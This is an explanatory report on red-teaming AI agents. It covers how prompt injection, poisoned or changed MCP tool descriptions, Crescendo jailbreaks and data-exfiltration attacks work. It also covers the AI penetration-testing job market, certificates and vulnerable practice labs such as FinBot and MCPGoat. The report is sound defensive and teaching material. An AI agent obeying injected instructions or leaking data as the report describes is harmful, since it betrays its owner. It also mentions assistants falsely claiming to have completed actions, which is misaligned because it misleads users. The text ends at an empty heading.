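# Red-teaming AI agents: the AI penetration tester's work and the deliberately vulnerable labs used to practise it

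## What an AI agent is and how it is attacked

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on the results. Agents answer mail, browse the web, run code and handle bank accounts, and they must read text written by strangers to do so. Red-teaming an agent means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find out what a hostile outsider could make it do. AI penetration testers practise this on vulnerable labs, which are systems built with known flaws so that breaking them harms no one. Both the job and the labs come from ordinary computer security, whose terms only partly fit agents.

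### One turn of the loop

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system whose core decision module is a language model that plans, invokes tools, acts in an external environment and adapts to the feedback. It divides an agent's work into eight stages: perceiving the request, retrieving stored information, reasoning, planning, choosing an action, executing it, observing the result and reflecting on the output. Simple agents skip several of these stages. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Because the model only produces text, the harness carries out any action that affects the outside world.

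The standard example is an assistant that reads email. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", imagines one called Marvin in his collected posts, *Prompt injection* (2025). Marvin's owner asks it to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. The turn then runs roughly as follows.

1. The harness joins several texts into one input: the developer's instructions, a description of each available tool and the owner's request.
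2. The model continues that text with a request for a tool, in a syntax the developer chose. Here it requests a search of the mailbox for Julia's name.
3. Ordinary code recognises the syntax, runs the search under the owner's account and appends Julia's email to the input. An outsider's text has now entered.
4. The harness runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes its next request, to add items to the list, and the harness carries that out too.
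5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer in place of a tool request.

Step 3 crosses a trust boundary, a point where data from a less trusted source reaches a more trusted component. Anyone who knows the owner's address can put text in the same position as Julia's. If an email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the model may write a deletion request at step 4. The harness has little to distinguish this from a request the owner wanted, because the syntax and account are both correct. Willison adds that filtering incoming mail for tool syntax is easy but does not stop the attack, because the attacker writes an ordinary sentence and the model converts it into the tool request.

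### Why instructions and data run together

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US standards agency NIST, calls this attack agent hijacking. Its paper *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) traces the attack to an old fault in computing, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The best-known example of this fault is SQL injection, in which a visitor types something into a web form and the site's database executes it as a command.

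In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous to compare the two attacks. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and at that level the developer's instructions and Julia's email are the same kind of input. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

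Developers label each part of an agent's input by source (developer, user, tool output) and train models to give some labels more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly these labels affect a model's internal activations. They put the same passages of neutral web text under each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to infer the label from those activations. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. The style of the text outweighed its label in all three models, with the classifier rating the text 79% to 88% user and only 9% to 18% tool.

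This confusion also correlates with the agent's behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues found stronger evidence that the confusion affects behaviour by rewording an attack to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument, which reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

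Crude injections, however, rarely work on most current models. In the same paper, a plain command hidden in a web page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, a small open model on which it succeeded in 26%. Ye and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, meaning that the models recognise familiar attacks from training without recognising the source of the text. If they are right, a model can do very well on known attacks and badly on a new one. Results from human attackers are consistent with this interpretation. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people attacked agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

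### Why the damage depends on permissions

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he thinks nobody can fully repair a language model, so the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and consider what could happen when it does. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An injected email might make a read-only assistant produce a misleading summary, but if the assistant can also send and delete mail, the owner might lose the mailbox.

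In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (simonw, 2025), Willison named three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant may have all three as soon as it is installed. Users also increase the risk by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers, even though each tool may be tolerable alone. They make these connections through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools on separate servers.

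A hijacked agent can destroy or alter things as well as steal data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison reviewed in November 2025, widens the last condition, external communication, to include any change of state. The rule allows an agent at most two of the following in a session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three needs supervision, such as a human who approves its actions. Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as "safe", when it can do harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Willison had already doubted human approval, because people who must approve everything soon click "OK" without reading.

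 That is, Willison expects the approval step to fail through simple fatigue.

David C describes a stricter rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent reading a random correspondent's email should not be able to send mail from the owner's account, because nobody would give the correspondent that power.

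Limits of this kind also help when there is no injection. Willison (2026) discussed an attack on a coding agent in which the safety classifier let a malware process start and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a hostile instruction. Willison agreed and called the attack a "confused environment attack". He advised running such agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping credentials away from them.

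### Injection and jailbreak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and offer a large discount. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where the agent will read it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm.

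Security writers disagree about whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a security community known for its lists of common software flaws, says it is, and also counts a user who triggers odd behaviour by accident as direct injection. Willison (2024) had already complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He wants to keep the terms separate because he thinks developers who confuse them dismiss the problem as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

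His argument is the stronger one for anyone testing agents. Forwarding an email is harmless in itself, so a model has no general reason to refuse. A model that refuses every request for napalm instructions may still forward the wrong email to the wrong person, and a test of only jailbreaks would miss that failure.

### Penetration test, red-team exercise and benchmark

NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* gives seven definitions. In one, assessors use all available documentation; in another, they mimic real-world attacks and look for combinations of flaws. Three, in nearly the same words, describe assessors who work under specific constraints and try to get around a system's security features. NIST's security control on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, lists time, resources and skills among those constraints and requires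 more than an automated scan. For the email assistant, a penetration tester might receive a test mailbox, a list of tools in scope and a week to work. The tester then delivers a set of flaws with proof of each.

A red-team exercise starts from an adversary's goal. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. If the goal were the payroll file, for example, the team might try to get it through the assistant, or could telephone an employee instead. According to the control text on ATO Pathways, penetration testing may be mainly laboratory work, while red-team exercises can include social engineering and give a more comprehensive assessment.

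A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that yields comparable scores. Researchers at ETH Zurich developed AgentDojo, which simulates four settings (a workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking). Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, the benchmark measures usefulness as well as resistance to attack. Measuring usefulness matters because an agent that does nothing would score well on resistance alone.

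Fixed tasks make scores comparable, but the scores can become outdated. CAISI ran AgentDojo on an agent using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the user tasks and tested them on others, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the gap is a good reason to ask who wrote the attacks behind any low score.

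People use these names even more loosely in AI work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use "red teaming" to cover adversarial testing, jailbreaking and related approaches. Shahriar and colleagues use it for AI agents that attack ordinary computer systems. One of their examples, PentestGPT, keeps a tree of pending tasks as it works through practice machines on HackTheBox and VulnHub. Vendors and job advertisements may use "AI pentesting" both for this and for the work of a person who tests AI systems. A buyer can find out which is meant by asking what the target is. In this report, an AI penetration tester is a person who tests AI systems.

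### Attack success rate

The usual way to put a number on any of this is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attempts judged successful ÷ attempts made

If 12 of 60 hostile emails cause the assistant to forward a message, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. Both the numerator and the denominator need a definition. A judge, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, because a judge is often a highly imperfect version of what the tester cares about. For example, a judge that searches the assistant's reply for the word "forwarded" will count a success when the assistant claimed to forward a message but did not, an error that checking the outgoing mail would avoid.

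When measuring attack success rate (ASR), an attempt can mean a single try or the best of many tries at the same goal. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the meaning of ASR differs between studies and even within them, so a method with a 65% ASR is not necessarily better than one with 40%. An average ASR also doesn't show what an attacker would gain. CAISI's five injection tasks had a mean success rate of 57%, but they ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's five largest files.

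### From insecure websites to insecure agents

Security people have long learned by attacking software built to be vulnerable. WebGoat, an OWASP project, is an insecure web application arranged as lessons. Damn Vulnerable Web Application offers common web flaws at several levels of difficulty, and Juice Shop, also from OWASP, is a fake online store with a scoreboard that records each solved challenge. The learner runs a private copy, attacks a flaw that is known to exist and finds out immediately whether the attack worked.

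OWASP's *Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF)* (2025) demonstrates FinBot, an agent lab in which players try to manipulate the goals of an agent in a simulated financial-services application. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a hidden token or a checked condition proves that an attack worked.

Agents are awkward to test because they are probabilistic and can respond differently to the same email on two consecutive runs. By contrast, a SQL injection string that breaks into an unchanged copy of Damn Vulnerable Web Application today will normally work tomorrow, and a parameterised query will stop it every time. When CAISI tried each of its five injection tasks 25 times on the same 2024 model, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

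A learner therefore can't judge an attack from one attempt, because a good attack can fail and a poor one can succeed by luck. Repairs are also harder to confirm. If the developer adds a warning to the agent's instructions and the old attack then fails, the warning may have worked, or the attack may succeed on the next run. If the developer instead removes the agent's permission to send mail, the harness has no mail tool to run, whatever the model writes, and the tester can confirm that without repeating the attack.

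## Who tests agents and what they need to know

Employers mostly add this work to existing security jobs. Some now advertise for an "AI red team engineer", though they often require ordinary penetration testing as well.

### New duties in an old job

SANS Institute (2026), a company that sells security training, screened 10,643 job postings in September 2026 for a careers guide, which gives the broadest look at the market. The guide names an employer only if someone had read one of its open postings on a public career site or applicant-tracking system, and it includes only pay that the employer disclosed. Employers hire for four of the ten roles it describes under dedicated titles: AI/ML Security Engineer, AI Red Team Engineer, AI Governance and Security Risk Lead, and AI Security Architect. Five others are existing security jobs that have taken on AI duties, and one is work that no employer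 has yet given a title.

The method is much better than the one SANS used a year earlier. SANS Institute's *AI Cybersecurity Careers*, from July 2025, also listed ten roles, but drew them from conference talks, expert discussions and the company's own course development. The list included a "Quantum-AI Security Specialist". No role on it had attacking the employer's own AI as its main task; the "AI Offensive Orchestrator" would instead run AI agents that attack ordinary networks.

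SANS still has a financial interest in the result, because the 2026 guide pairs each role with a SANS course and certification. If existing jobs are changing, every security analyst is a possible customer. The figure of 10,643 is the number of postings screened, not the number of AI jobs found, so it is a poor measure of the size of the market.

Individual advertisements nevertheless support the main finding. Evolve Security's *Senior Application Security Tester & AI Red Team Subject Matter Expert* (2026) requires mastery of web and API security for a job testing clients' most complex applications and building the company's AI red-team practice. Virtual Vocations' *AI Red Team Engineer* (2026) combines attacks on agents with full penetration tests of web applications, APIs and cloud systems. Another advertisement, *AI Red Team Security Engineer*, adds phishing simulations. *Product Security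 Senior Penetration Tester* keeps the old title but lists language-model testing among the skills. The startup Casco seeks the same mixture in its *Offensive Security Engineer* advertisement.

Some jobs with "red team" in the title have a different target. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist Cyber* studies how much the company's models could help real attackers, and whether its safeguards hold up against them. Handshake's *AI Red Teamer, Cybersecurity (Remote)* (2026) is part of a business that creates evaluations with AI laboratories. An applicant who wants to break into email assistants might rarely do so in either job.

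Pay varies widely. The table adds three roles: *Security Engineer Agent Security*, again at OpenAI; *Senior Security Engineer Agentic AI* at the security consultancy Trail of Bits; and *Red Team Engineer* at the AI security company Gray Swan.

| Employer | Post | Advertised US pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security engineer, agent security | $266,000–$445,000 plus equity |
| Handshake | AI red teamer, cybersecurity | $130,000–$250,000 |
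| Trail of Bits | Senior security engineer, agentic AI | $100,000–$220,000 base |
| Evolve Security | Senior tester and AI red-team expert | $160,000–$210,000 |
| Casco | Offensive security engineer | $200,000 |
| Gray Swan AI | Red team engineer | From $110,000 |

Six advertisements are too few to establish a market rate, and OpenAI's range is well above the others. ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles* reports a SANS figure of up to $220,000 for an "AI Red Team Specialist", which is near the top of several of these ranges. Job boards' own estimates are less reliable: isecjobs estimates $150,000 to $187,000 for Evolve Security's job title, but the employer offers up to $210,000.

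The NICE Framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity work, also treats AI security as something many jobs need. It lists AI security as a competency area, which is a body of knowledge and skill, rather than a work role, which is a set of tasks somebody performs. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) gave the area 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements. NIST wrote seven of the skill statements for the release and reused 13 existing ones. The area's description broadly covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, so a hiring manager would need something more specific to define a tester's job.

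NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added one work role, for supply-chain risk, and none for AI security. NIST may add an AI security role later, since it said in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* that it would include AI-related tasks in both existing and new roles.

### What the law requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing (red-teaming) of those models. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so the duty falls on a small number of large developers. A company that only connects one of these models to its mailboxes has no duty under Article 55 to test the resulting agent.

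Executive Order 14110 used to be the usual US example of a rule on AI red teaming, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a reason red teaming became standard practice. Older security rules can apply to AI agents without mentioning AI. For example, US federal agencies must apply NIST's penetration-testing control to their high-impact systems, including any agents inside them.

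Intelligent CISO's *Issue 97* describes a SANS workforce survey in which the share of organisations saying that regulation affects their hiring rose from 40% in 2025 to 95% in 2026. The question covered all cybersecurity hiring, however, and new laws alone seem unlikely to explain a 55-point rise in one year.

### The skills, in working order

The training company OffSec calls the move from penetration testing to AI work "evolutionary, not revolutionary" in *Careers in Offensive AI Security* (2026). In line with this view, OffSec's *Who Secures AI When It Touches Every Security Team* describes a six-stage training programme that begins with cybersecurity foundations and ends with the role of AI red team operator. SANS Institute similarly expects students on *SEC536*, its course on penetration testing AI systems, to know HTTP APIs and general web security, but treats a background in AI as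 optional.

Testers need to understand web, API and identity security first, because the harness acts through ordinary web services under somebody's account. OffSec's *Introducing the AI Red Teaming Upskill Program* (2026) includes the surrounding applications, cloud systems and identity systems in the tester's work. One job advertisement, *Global Red Team AI Engineer, Analyst*, lists prompt injection alongside OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account within set limits without knowing its password. Testers must be able to read those limits to tell whether an email assistant can access one employee's mailbox or everyone's.

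The tester also needs to know how a model processes input. SEC536 begins with how a model splits text into tokens, weighs them against each other and samples the next one. It teaches that safety training makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. A tester who thinks of the assistant's instructions as enforceable rules may recommend the wrong repair, such as adding "never forward invoices" to them, and consider the problem solved.

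Testers also need to know MCP and agent frameworks, the ready-made code from which developers build harnesses. Without this knowledge, they can't reliably inventory an agent's tools. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, which the harness passes to the model. The server's operator can change that description after the user has approved it, an attack that SEC536 covers as a "rug pull". A tester who copies the tool list once and never checks it again could miss a description that later became hostile.

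Scripting makes it practical to repeat tests. CAISI needed 125 runs to test its five injection tasks repeatedly. For every run, someone has to restore the mailbox, plant the email, start the agent and save the record, and a person doing this by hand will eventually forget to restore something. SANS says Python is useful for SEC536 but not required. Employers can be more demanding. Trail of Bits, for example, asks for strong knowledge of multiple programming languages and names about ten.

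Once the runs finish, the tester has to read the traces, which record what the agent read, which tools it called with which arguments, and what came back. Suppose the assistant did not forward the invoice. The trace may show that it read the hostile email and carried on with the owner's request, or that its mailbox search never returned the email, in which case the attempt tested nothing. Without the trace, a tester would count both as successful resistance. The tester should also read each response to the end, because people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described models that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway.

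The skill penetration testers are most likely to lack is experimental method, because most of their usual targets behave the same way each time. OffSec's *The Skills That Will Matter for Offensive AI Security in 2026* (2026) says that unpredictable behaviour changes how testers validate findings, reproduce them and explain the risk. Testers also need experimental method to find out which repair worked. If the developer rewrites the assistant's instructions and installs a new model on the same day, and fewer attacks then succeed, the tester can't tell which change was responsible. The tester needs to check each change separately, repeating the same attacks and some ordinary requests each time.

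Reporting comes last, and OffSec expects it to matter as much as finding the flaw. If a tester writes that "the model is vulnerable to prompt injection", a manager has little reason to act, especially one who has heard that no complete fix exists. The tester could instead write that anyone who knows an employee's address can make the assistant forward last month's invoices, and that removing one permission would prevent it, which is a repair the manager can assign to someone.

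### Dividing the work

Few people will be equally good at all of this, and OpenAI lets candidates for its cyber red team be stronger in either security or model evaluation and automation. Other employers want a broader mix of skills. Lakera's *AI Security Engineer*, a role the job board labels as junior, combines attacking systems, building automation and working with clients.

A team of three could split the work of testing the email assistant. A penetration tester would map the permissions and devise the attacks, and an evaluation engineer would build the software that resets the mailbox, repeats the attempts and saves the traces. The third member should be an engineer from the product team, who can explain the harness and make the repairs but shouldn't decide whether they worked. The penetration tester can own the scope and the report, while the evaluation engineer checks a sample of the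 claimed successes. A team of two can leave out the product engineer, who must still be available during the test.

The team needs a domain specialist when its own members can't recognise a harmful result. Anybody can check an outbox for a forwarded invoice, but if the agent approves insurance claims, the team may need a claims handler to say whether a manipulated payment would have looked normal. One interviewee in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires professionals. Another pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with harmless fiction. A specialist is also useful before the attacks begin, since a payroll clerk is more likely than a penetration tester to know which change would go unnoticed until payday.

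### How practitioners understand red teaming

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of hostile prompts. They found candidates mainly through public datasets on Hugging Face and papers with published code, then invited 76 of the 107 who qualified. Fifteen of those who accepted were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers excluded work on security exploits and code generation, so the study shows how people test the text that language models produce, but not how professional penetration testers attack agents.

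Twenty of the 22 participants saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about attack success rate, how much of the space they covered and whether their successful prompts really differed from one another. The other two saw it as detecting a known kind of bad output, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and measured results against labels prepared in advance. A search may find a kind of failure nobody had named, while a labelled set makes it easier to measure how often a known failure occurs.

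The study attributes the search view to training in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, and the detection view to training in natural language processing. The sample does not fit that explanation well, because 20 participants took the search view but only four had a background in machine learning or reinforcement learning. Fourteen described expertise in language models or language processing. The search view may be the common one among people who publish attack datasets.

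Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identify three blind spots that would matter in a test of an agent. Participants often ignored context, choosing datasets for size, availability or acceptance by other researchers rather than relevance to a real use. Nineteen of the 22 participants studied only single exchanges. A tester with the same habit might send an email assistant one hostile message and stop, missing an attack in which the first message gets a false supplier into the address book and a later one asks for payment. Participants also rarely asked who would be harmed. The same flaw has different consequences in a press officer's assistant, which reads strangers' email all day, and a finance director's assistant, which can access the company's accounts.

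Ten participants reused existing datasets and usually adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. Two complained that many entries in popular collections were rewordings of the same request. Participants also relied on language models to judge results, though one reported getting different scores for the same prompt. Eight used some human checking, mostly without clear criteria for choosing the checkers. One laboratory lost access to OpenAI's API because its research had triggered the rules against harmful content. A commercial tester can reduce this risk by agreeing terms with the model provider beforehand.

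### What the certificates can prove

Three security training organisations have announced hands-on certificates for this work. GIAC, the certification body affiliated with SANS, offers the GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT). Its exam objectives cover direct and indirect prompt injection, agents, MCP servers and the infrastructure around them. They also include attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Candidates work on virtual machines in a proctored exam, which they take remotely or at a test centre. They can buy the exam only with an affiliated course until general sale begins on 9 February 2027.

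The course behind it, SEC536, takes three days with an instructor or 18 hours of self-study. Of its 15 main labs, one covers attacks on agents and another covers attacks on MCP servers. The other labs cover topics such as computer vision, theft of model weights and ordinary web flaws in chat interfaces. Students keep the labs afterwards, which helps because three days is little time to practise so many techniques.

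Hack The Box, a company known for its practice machines, launched the Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) certification in April 2026. According to its *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), candidates spend seven days assessing a simulated corporate environment. The content ranges from language-model attacks to data poisoning and privacy, so it suits someone who will test other machine-learning systems as well as agents. The company sells the exam voucher and training through an annual subscription. Hack The Box's *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available* describes the preparation as 12 practical modules built with Google.

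OffSec announced its certificate, OSAI, for spring 2026 and was still building it in late February. The company promised realistic labs and practical red-team scenarios based on how companies now deploy AI. Candidates may want to ask how much of the exam covers agents, how long it lasts, whether it is supervised and whether it requires a written report.

A supervised practical exam can prove that a particular person carried out certain attacks on a prepared system. A seven-day assessment can also show whether someone can organise a longer investigation. But the exam's designers put flaws into the target, so candidates know there is something to find. On a paid engagement, a tester who goes a week without a successful attack may have to decide whether that is useful evidence about the agent or whether the attacks were poor.

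The three sellers' announcements include no evidence that certificate holders find more flaws in working agents than other testers do. There has also been little time to collect any, since COAE is six months old and GAIPT is not yet on general sale. An employer can treat a certificate as evidence of practice, but a candidate who has worked through free labs and kept good notes can also provide such evidence.

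Gray Swan tests applicants more directly. It asks for a portfolio, sets a short exercise based on the job and holds a 90-minute technical interview with live coding, in which some tasks require AI and others do not. An employer hiring an agent tester could give candidates a small email assistant and a few traces, including one where the assistant claims to have forwarded a message but never called the tool. A candidate who reports that trace as a successful attack has relied on the assistant's claim without checking whether it called the tool.

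## Choosing a deliberately vulnerable agent to practise on

The right lab depends on what the learner wants to practise. GitHub's ProdBot is a good first lab because it needs no installation. Damn Vulnerable MCP Server and MCPGoat focus on tool security. FinBot has several agents that pass work to one another, and it has been used in a three-hour group workshop. Anyone checking a scanner needs both flawed and repaired targets, as in MCPGoat or Damn Vulnerable AI Agent, because a scanner that reports a flaw everywhere would appear perfect if tested only on flawed targets.

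### A first lesson

ProdBot is the target in the fourth season of the Secure Code Game, a free course that runs in a browser. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* describes it as an assistant that turns plain English into terminal commands. The player wins by getting ProdBot to reveal the contents of password.txt. On the first level, ProdBot only runs commands in a restricted workspace. Later levels add a simulated web, then MCP servers, then memory and ready-made skills, and finally a group of six agents, so hostile text has more ways to reach the agent. The season takes about two hours and needs no coding. GitHub limits requests to its models, so a player who tries many attacks may have to wait.

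Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* take more work to set up. The learner needs Docker, which runs software in self-contained packages, and paid access to a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The 12 labs come from a course that Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez first taught at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2024, and Microsoft built a video series around them in July 2025.

Most of these labs are about chatbots rather than agents. In nine of the 12, the learner controls only the messages typed into the chat. In four of those, the learner tries to extract a secret from a password file or the chatbot's instructions, and in the other five the learner uses Crescendo, a jailbreak that escalates over several messages. In the remaining three labs, the learner edits a mock web page that the chatbot reads, which is much closer to attacking an email assistant. In all 12 labs, the weakness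 is in how the model and its filters handle text, not in the code of a tool.

In one Crescendo lab, the learner tries to get a model to give instructions for producing botulinum toxin. In another, the goal is only to make it produce profanity about inflation. Microsoft automates both with the same notebook and a different objective, so a learner can practise the technique on the inflation lab.

The learner also decides whether an attempt succeeded. Reviewers read and scored the conversations in the original course, but the standard installation has no scoring and doesn't track progress, so a beginner working alone could accept a password the model had made up. Microsoft doesn't supply a repaired version either, but it sets one task (instructions for a Molotov cocktail) three times, once with the safety filters off and twice behind guardrails. Comparing those attempts gives some idea of what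 the guardrails add.

### Tool security

harishsg993010's *Damn Vulnerable Model Context Protocol (DVMCP)*, which also goes by the name Damn Vulnerable MCP Server, has ten challenges in three levels. The learner connects an MCP client, such as the coding assistant Cline, and so chooses the model as well as the attack.

- The three easy challenges cover prompt injection, poisoned tool descriptions and excessive permissions.
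- The four medium ones cover a tool that changes after approval, a tool that takes the place of another, indirect prompt injection and the theft of stored access tokens.
- The three hard ones involve running code on the server, taking remote control of it and chaining at least three flaws together.

All the flaws are in the servers, but exploiting some of them depends on the client's model. A poisoned tool description has no effect unless the model follows it, so an attack that works for one learner may fail for another who uses a different model. The network tool in the ninth challenge, however, passes unchecked input to the operating system whichever model calls it. Learners solve a challenge by obtaining the protected information or access, and can then consult a written solution. The project has no repaired servers for comparison.

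The challenge guide by harishsg993010 lists ports 8001 to 8010, but the Docker command opens 9001 to 9010. The project, which dates from April 2025, is also easy to confuse by name with Kyze-Labs' *DVMCP*, a separate project with 38 challenges at four levels and 28 vulnerable tools in an invented company. Anyone following a walkthrough should check whose repository it refers to.

Dhal's *MCPGoat* (2026) is better for learning to fix vulnerabilities. It has 26 challenges, each with three difficulty levels and a fourth, secure level on which every documented attack should fail. In the SQL injection challenge, for example, the easy level has no filter, the moderate level blocks some keywords, the difficult level returns only a count, and the secure level uses a parameterised query. Each challenge has a separate flag at each difficulty level, 78 in all, which the learner submits to a scoreboard.

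MCPGoat also includes a victim agent that performs harmless tasks, such as summarising an inbox, while the server tries to manipulate it. By default, a fixed script stands in for the model. With this script, all three attacks succeed against the ordinary agent and none succeed against a defended one, which treats tool descriptions and results as data. Because Dhal wrote the script, these results show what a successful attack looks like but not how often it would work on a real model. The learner can test that by replacing the script with a model run through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

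### Several agents and a team

FinBot has grown since OWASP demonstrated it in August 2025. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* describes that earlier version, which focused only on goal manipulation. On 14 April 2026, OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* announced a platform that simulates how a business registers suppliers and pays their invoices. The attacks now range from prompt injection to running code on a server.

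*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a guide for a workshop held a week later, gives the fullest description. In FinBot, one agent routes work to five others, which register suppliers, process invoices, review compliance, make payments and send messages. Five MCP servers provide the agents' tools.

The learner plays several roles through separate web pages. The supplier submits invoices, uploads documents and chats with an assistant, and the attacker can rewrite the descriptions of the agents' tools. Other pages are for an administrator, who watches the agents work, and a defender.

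The flawed component changes from lab to lab. In the first, the harness puts a supplier's invoice text straight into the agent's prompt. In the second, the approval policy exists only as written instructions, so no code prevents an improper approval. The third has a more traditional flaw. The website hides other suppliers' files, but the file server doesn't check who owns a file when an agent requests it. The fourth uses a poisoned tool description. In the fifth, a supplier's chat assistant has a tool for running scripts on the server, which it has no business reason to have.

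FinBot awards points when a detector observes a particular outcome, so there are no fixed flags to find. In the first lab, a language model judges how much of the agent's confidential rules has leaked, and the learner needs a score of at least 80 out of 100. In the second, the supplier must have a low trust rating, and the invoice must exceed $10,000 and have the status "approved". The first lab's scores might change if OWASP changed the judging model, whereas the second lab's result depends on facts in a database.

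Some challenges halve the points for crude prompt injection, which encourages learners to try subtler persuasion. The points are a poor guide to severity, though, because a finance department would lose the same money whichever method an attacker used.

In the sixth lab, which covers defence, the learner connects a service that inspects each tool call before it runs and returns "allow" or "block". The detector awards the points when the service returns "block" for an invoice approval, but the approval still goes through because FinBot only records the response. Oakley and Modalavalasa say this clearly, though a learner who skims the instructions may think the agent is now safe. The workshop has no repaired copy of FinBot on which to retry the earlier attacks.

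FinBot is convenient for a team exercise because it runs entirely in a browser. The workshop schedule allows 15 minutes for orientation, 15 to 25 minutes for each of the six labs and 20 minutes to finish. An organiser should keep the labs in order, since the approval thresholds that players extract in the first lab help them in the second. The organiser must also arrange the inspection service for the sixth lab, which the instructors supplied at the workshop. Faster players can move on to the rest of the platform's 19 challenges.

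### Flawed and protected copies

OpenA2A's Damn Vulnerable AI Agent (*damn-vulnerable-ai-agent*) is a set of small agents with different flaws. The documentation for version 0.9.2 lists 19 agents, although the number in the package description is 17. OpenA2A listed 14 for version 0.8.2 and has since added a research agent, a flight agent and protected copies of three agents.

The learner can message an agent, call some tools directly or pose as another agent. The flawed component varies by target. MemoryBot, for instance, keeps hostile instructions between sessions, and ToolBot has a tool that exposes files it should not. A dashboard tracks progress through the 22 challenges, logs attacks and highlights any leaked secrets in the agent's response.

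Learners can repeat an attack on SecureBot, a hardened agent, but the protected copies allow a fairer comparison because they run the same code as the flawed originals. In the main demonstration, an ordinary and a protected copy of RAGBot receive the same poisoned material, and both try to send data out. A test listener receives the data from the ordinary copy. On the protected copy, OpenA2A's access-control software, AIM, blocks the request because the agent has permission only to read documents and reply in chat. If the learner switches AIM off, the protected copy leaks data too.

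This is a good lesson in changing one thing at a time, although it also promotes OpenA2A's own product. OpenA2A says that AIM blocked one outbound tool call, but warns that the protected copy can still leak data in its chat replies.

OpenA2A also uses the fleet as the main target for its scanner, HackMyAgent. About 85 further scenarios come with lists of expected findings, but those lists contain the checks that HackMyAgent already triggers, so another company's scanner could find a real flaw that they omit. MCPGoat avoids this problem because its answers are flags. After each code change, an automatic test confirms that attacks still capture all 78 flags and that all 26 repaired challenges resist attack.

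OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab* suits someone who wants to build a target for a scanner. It has separate practice systems for a local model, document retrieval, MCP and a version of the automation tool n8n with four known vulnerabilities. It also includes worked examples for the scanners garak and promptfoo.

### The labs compared

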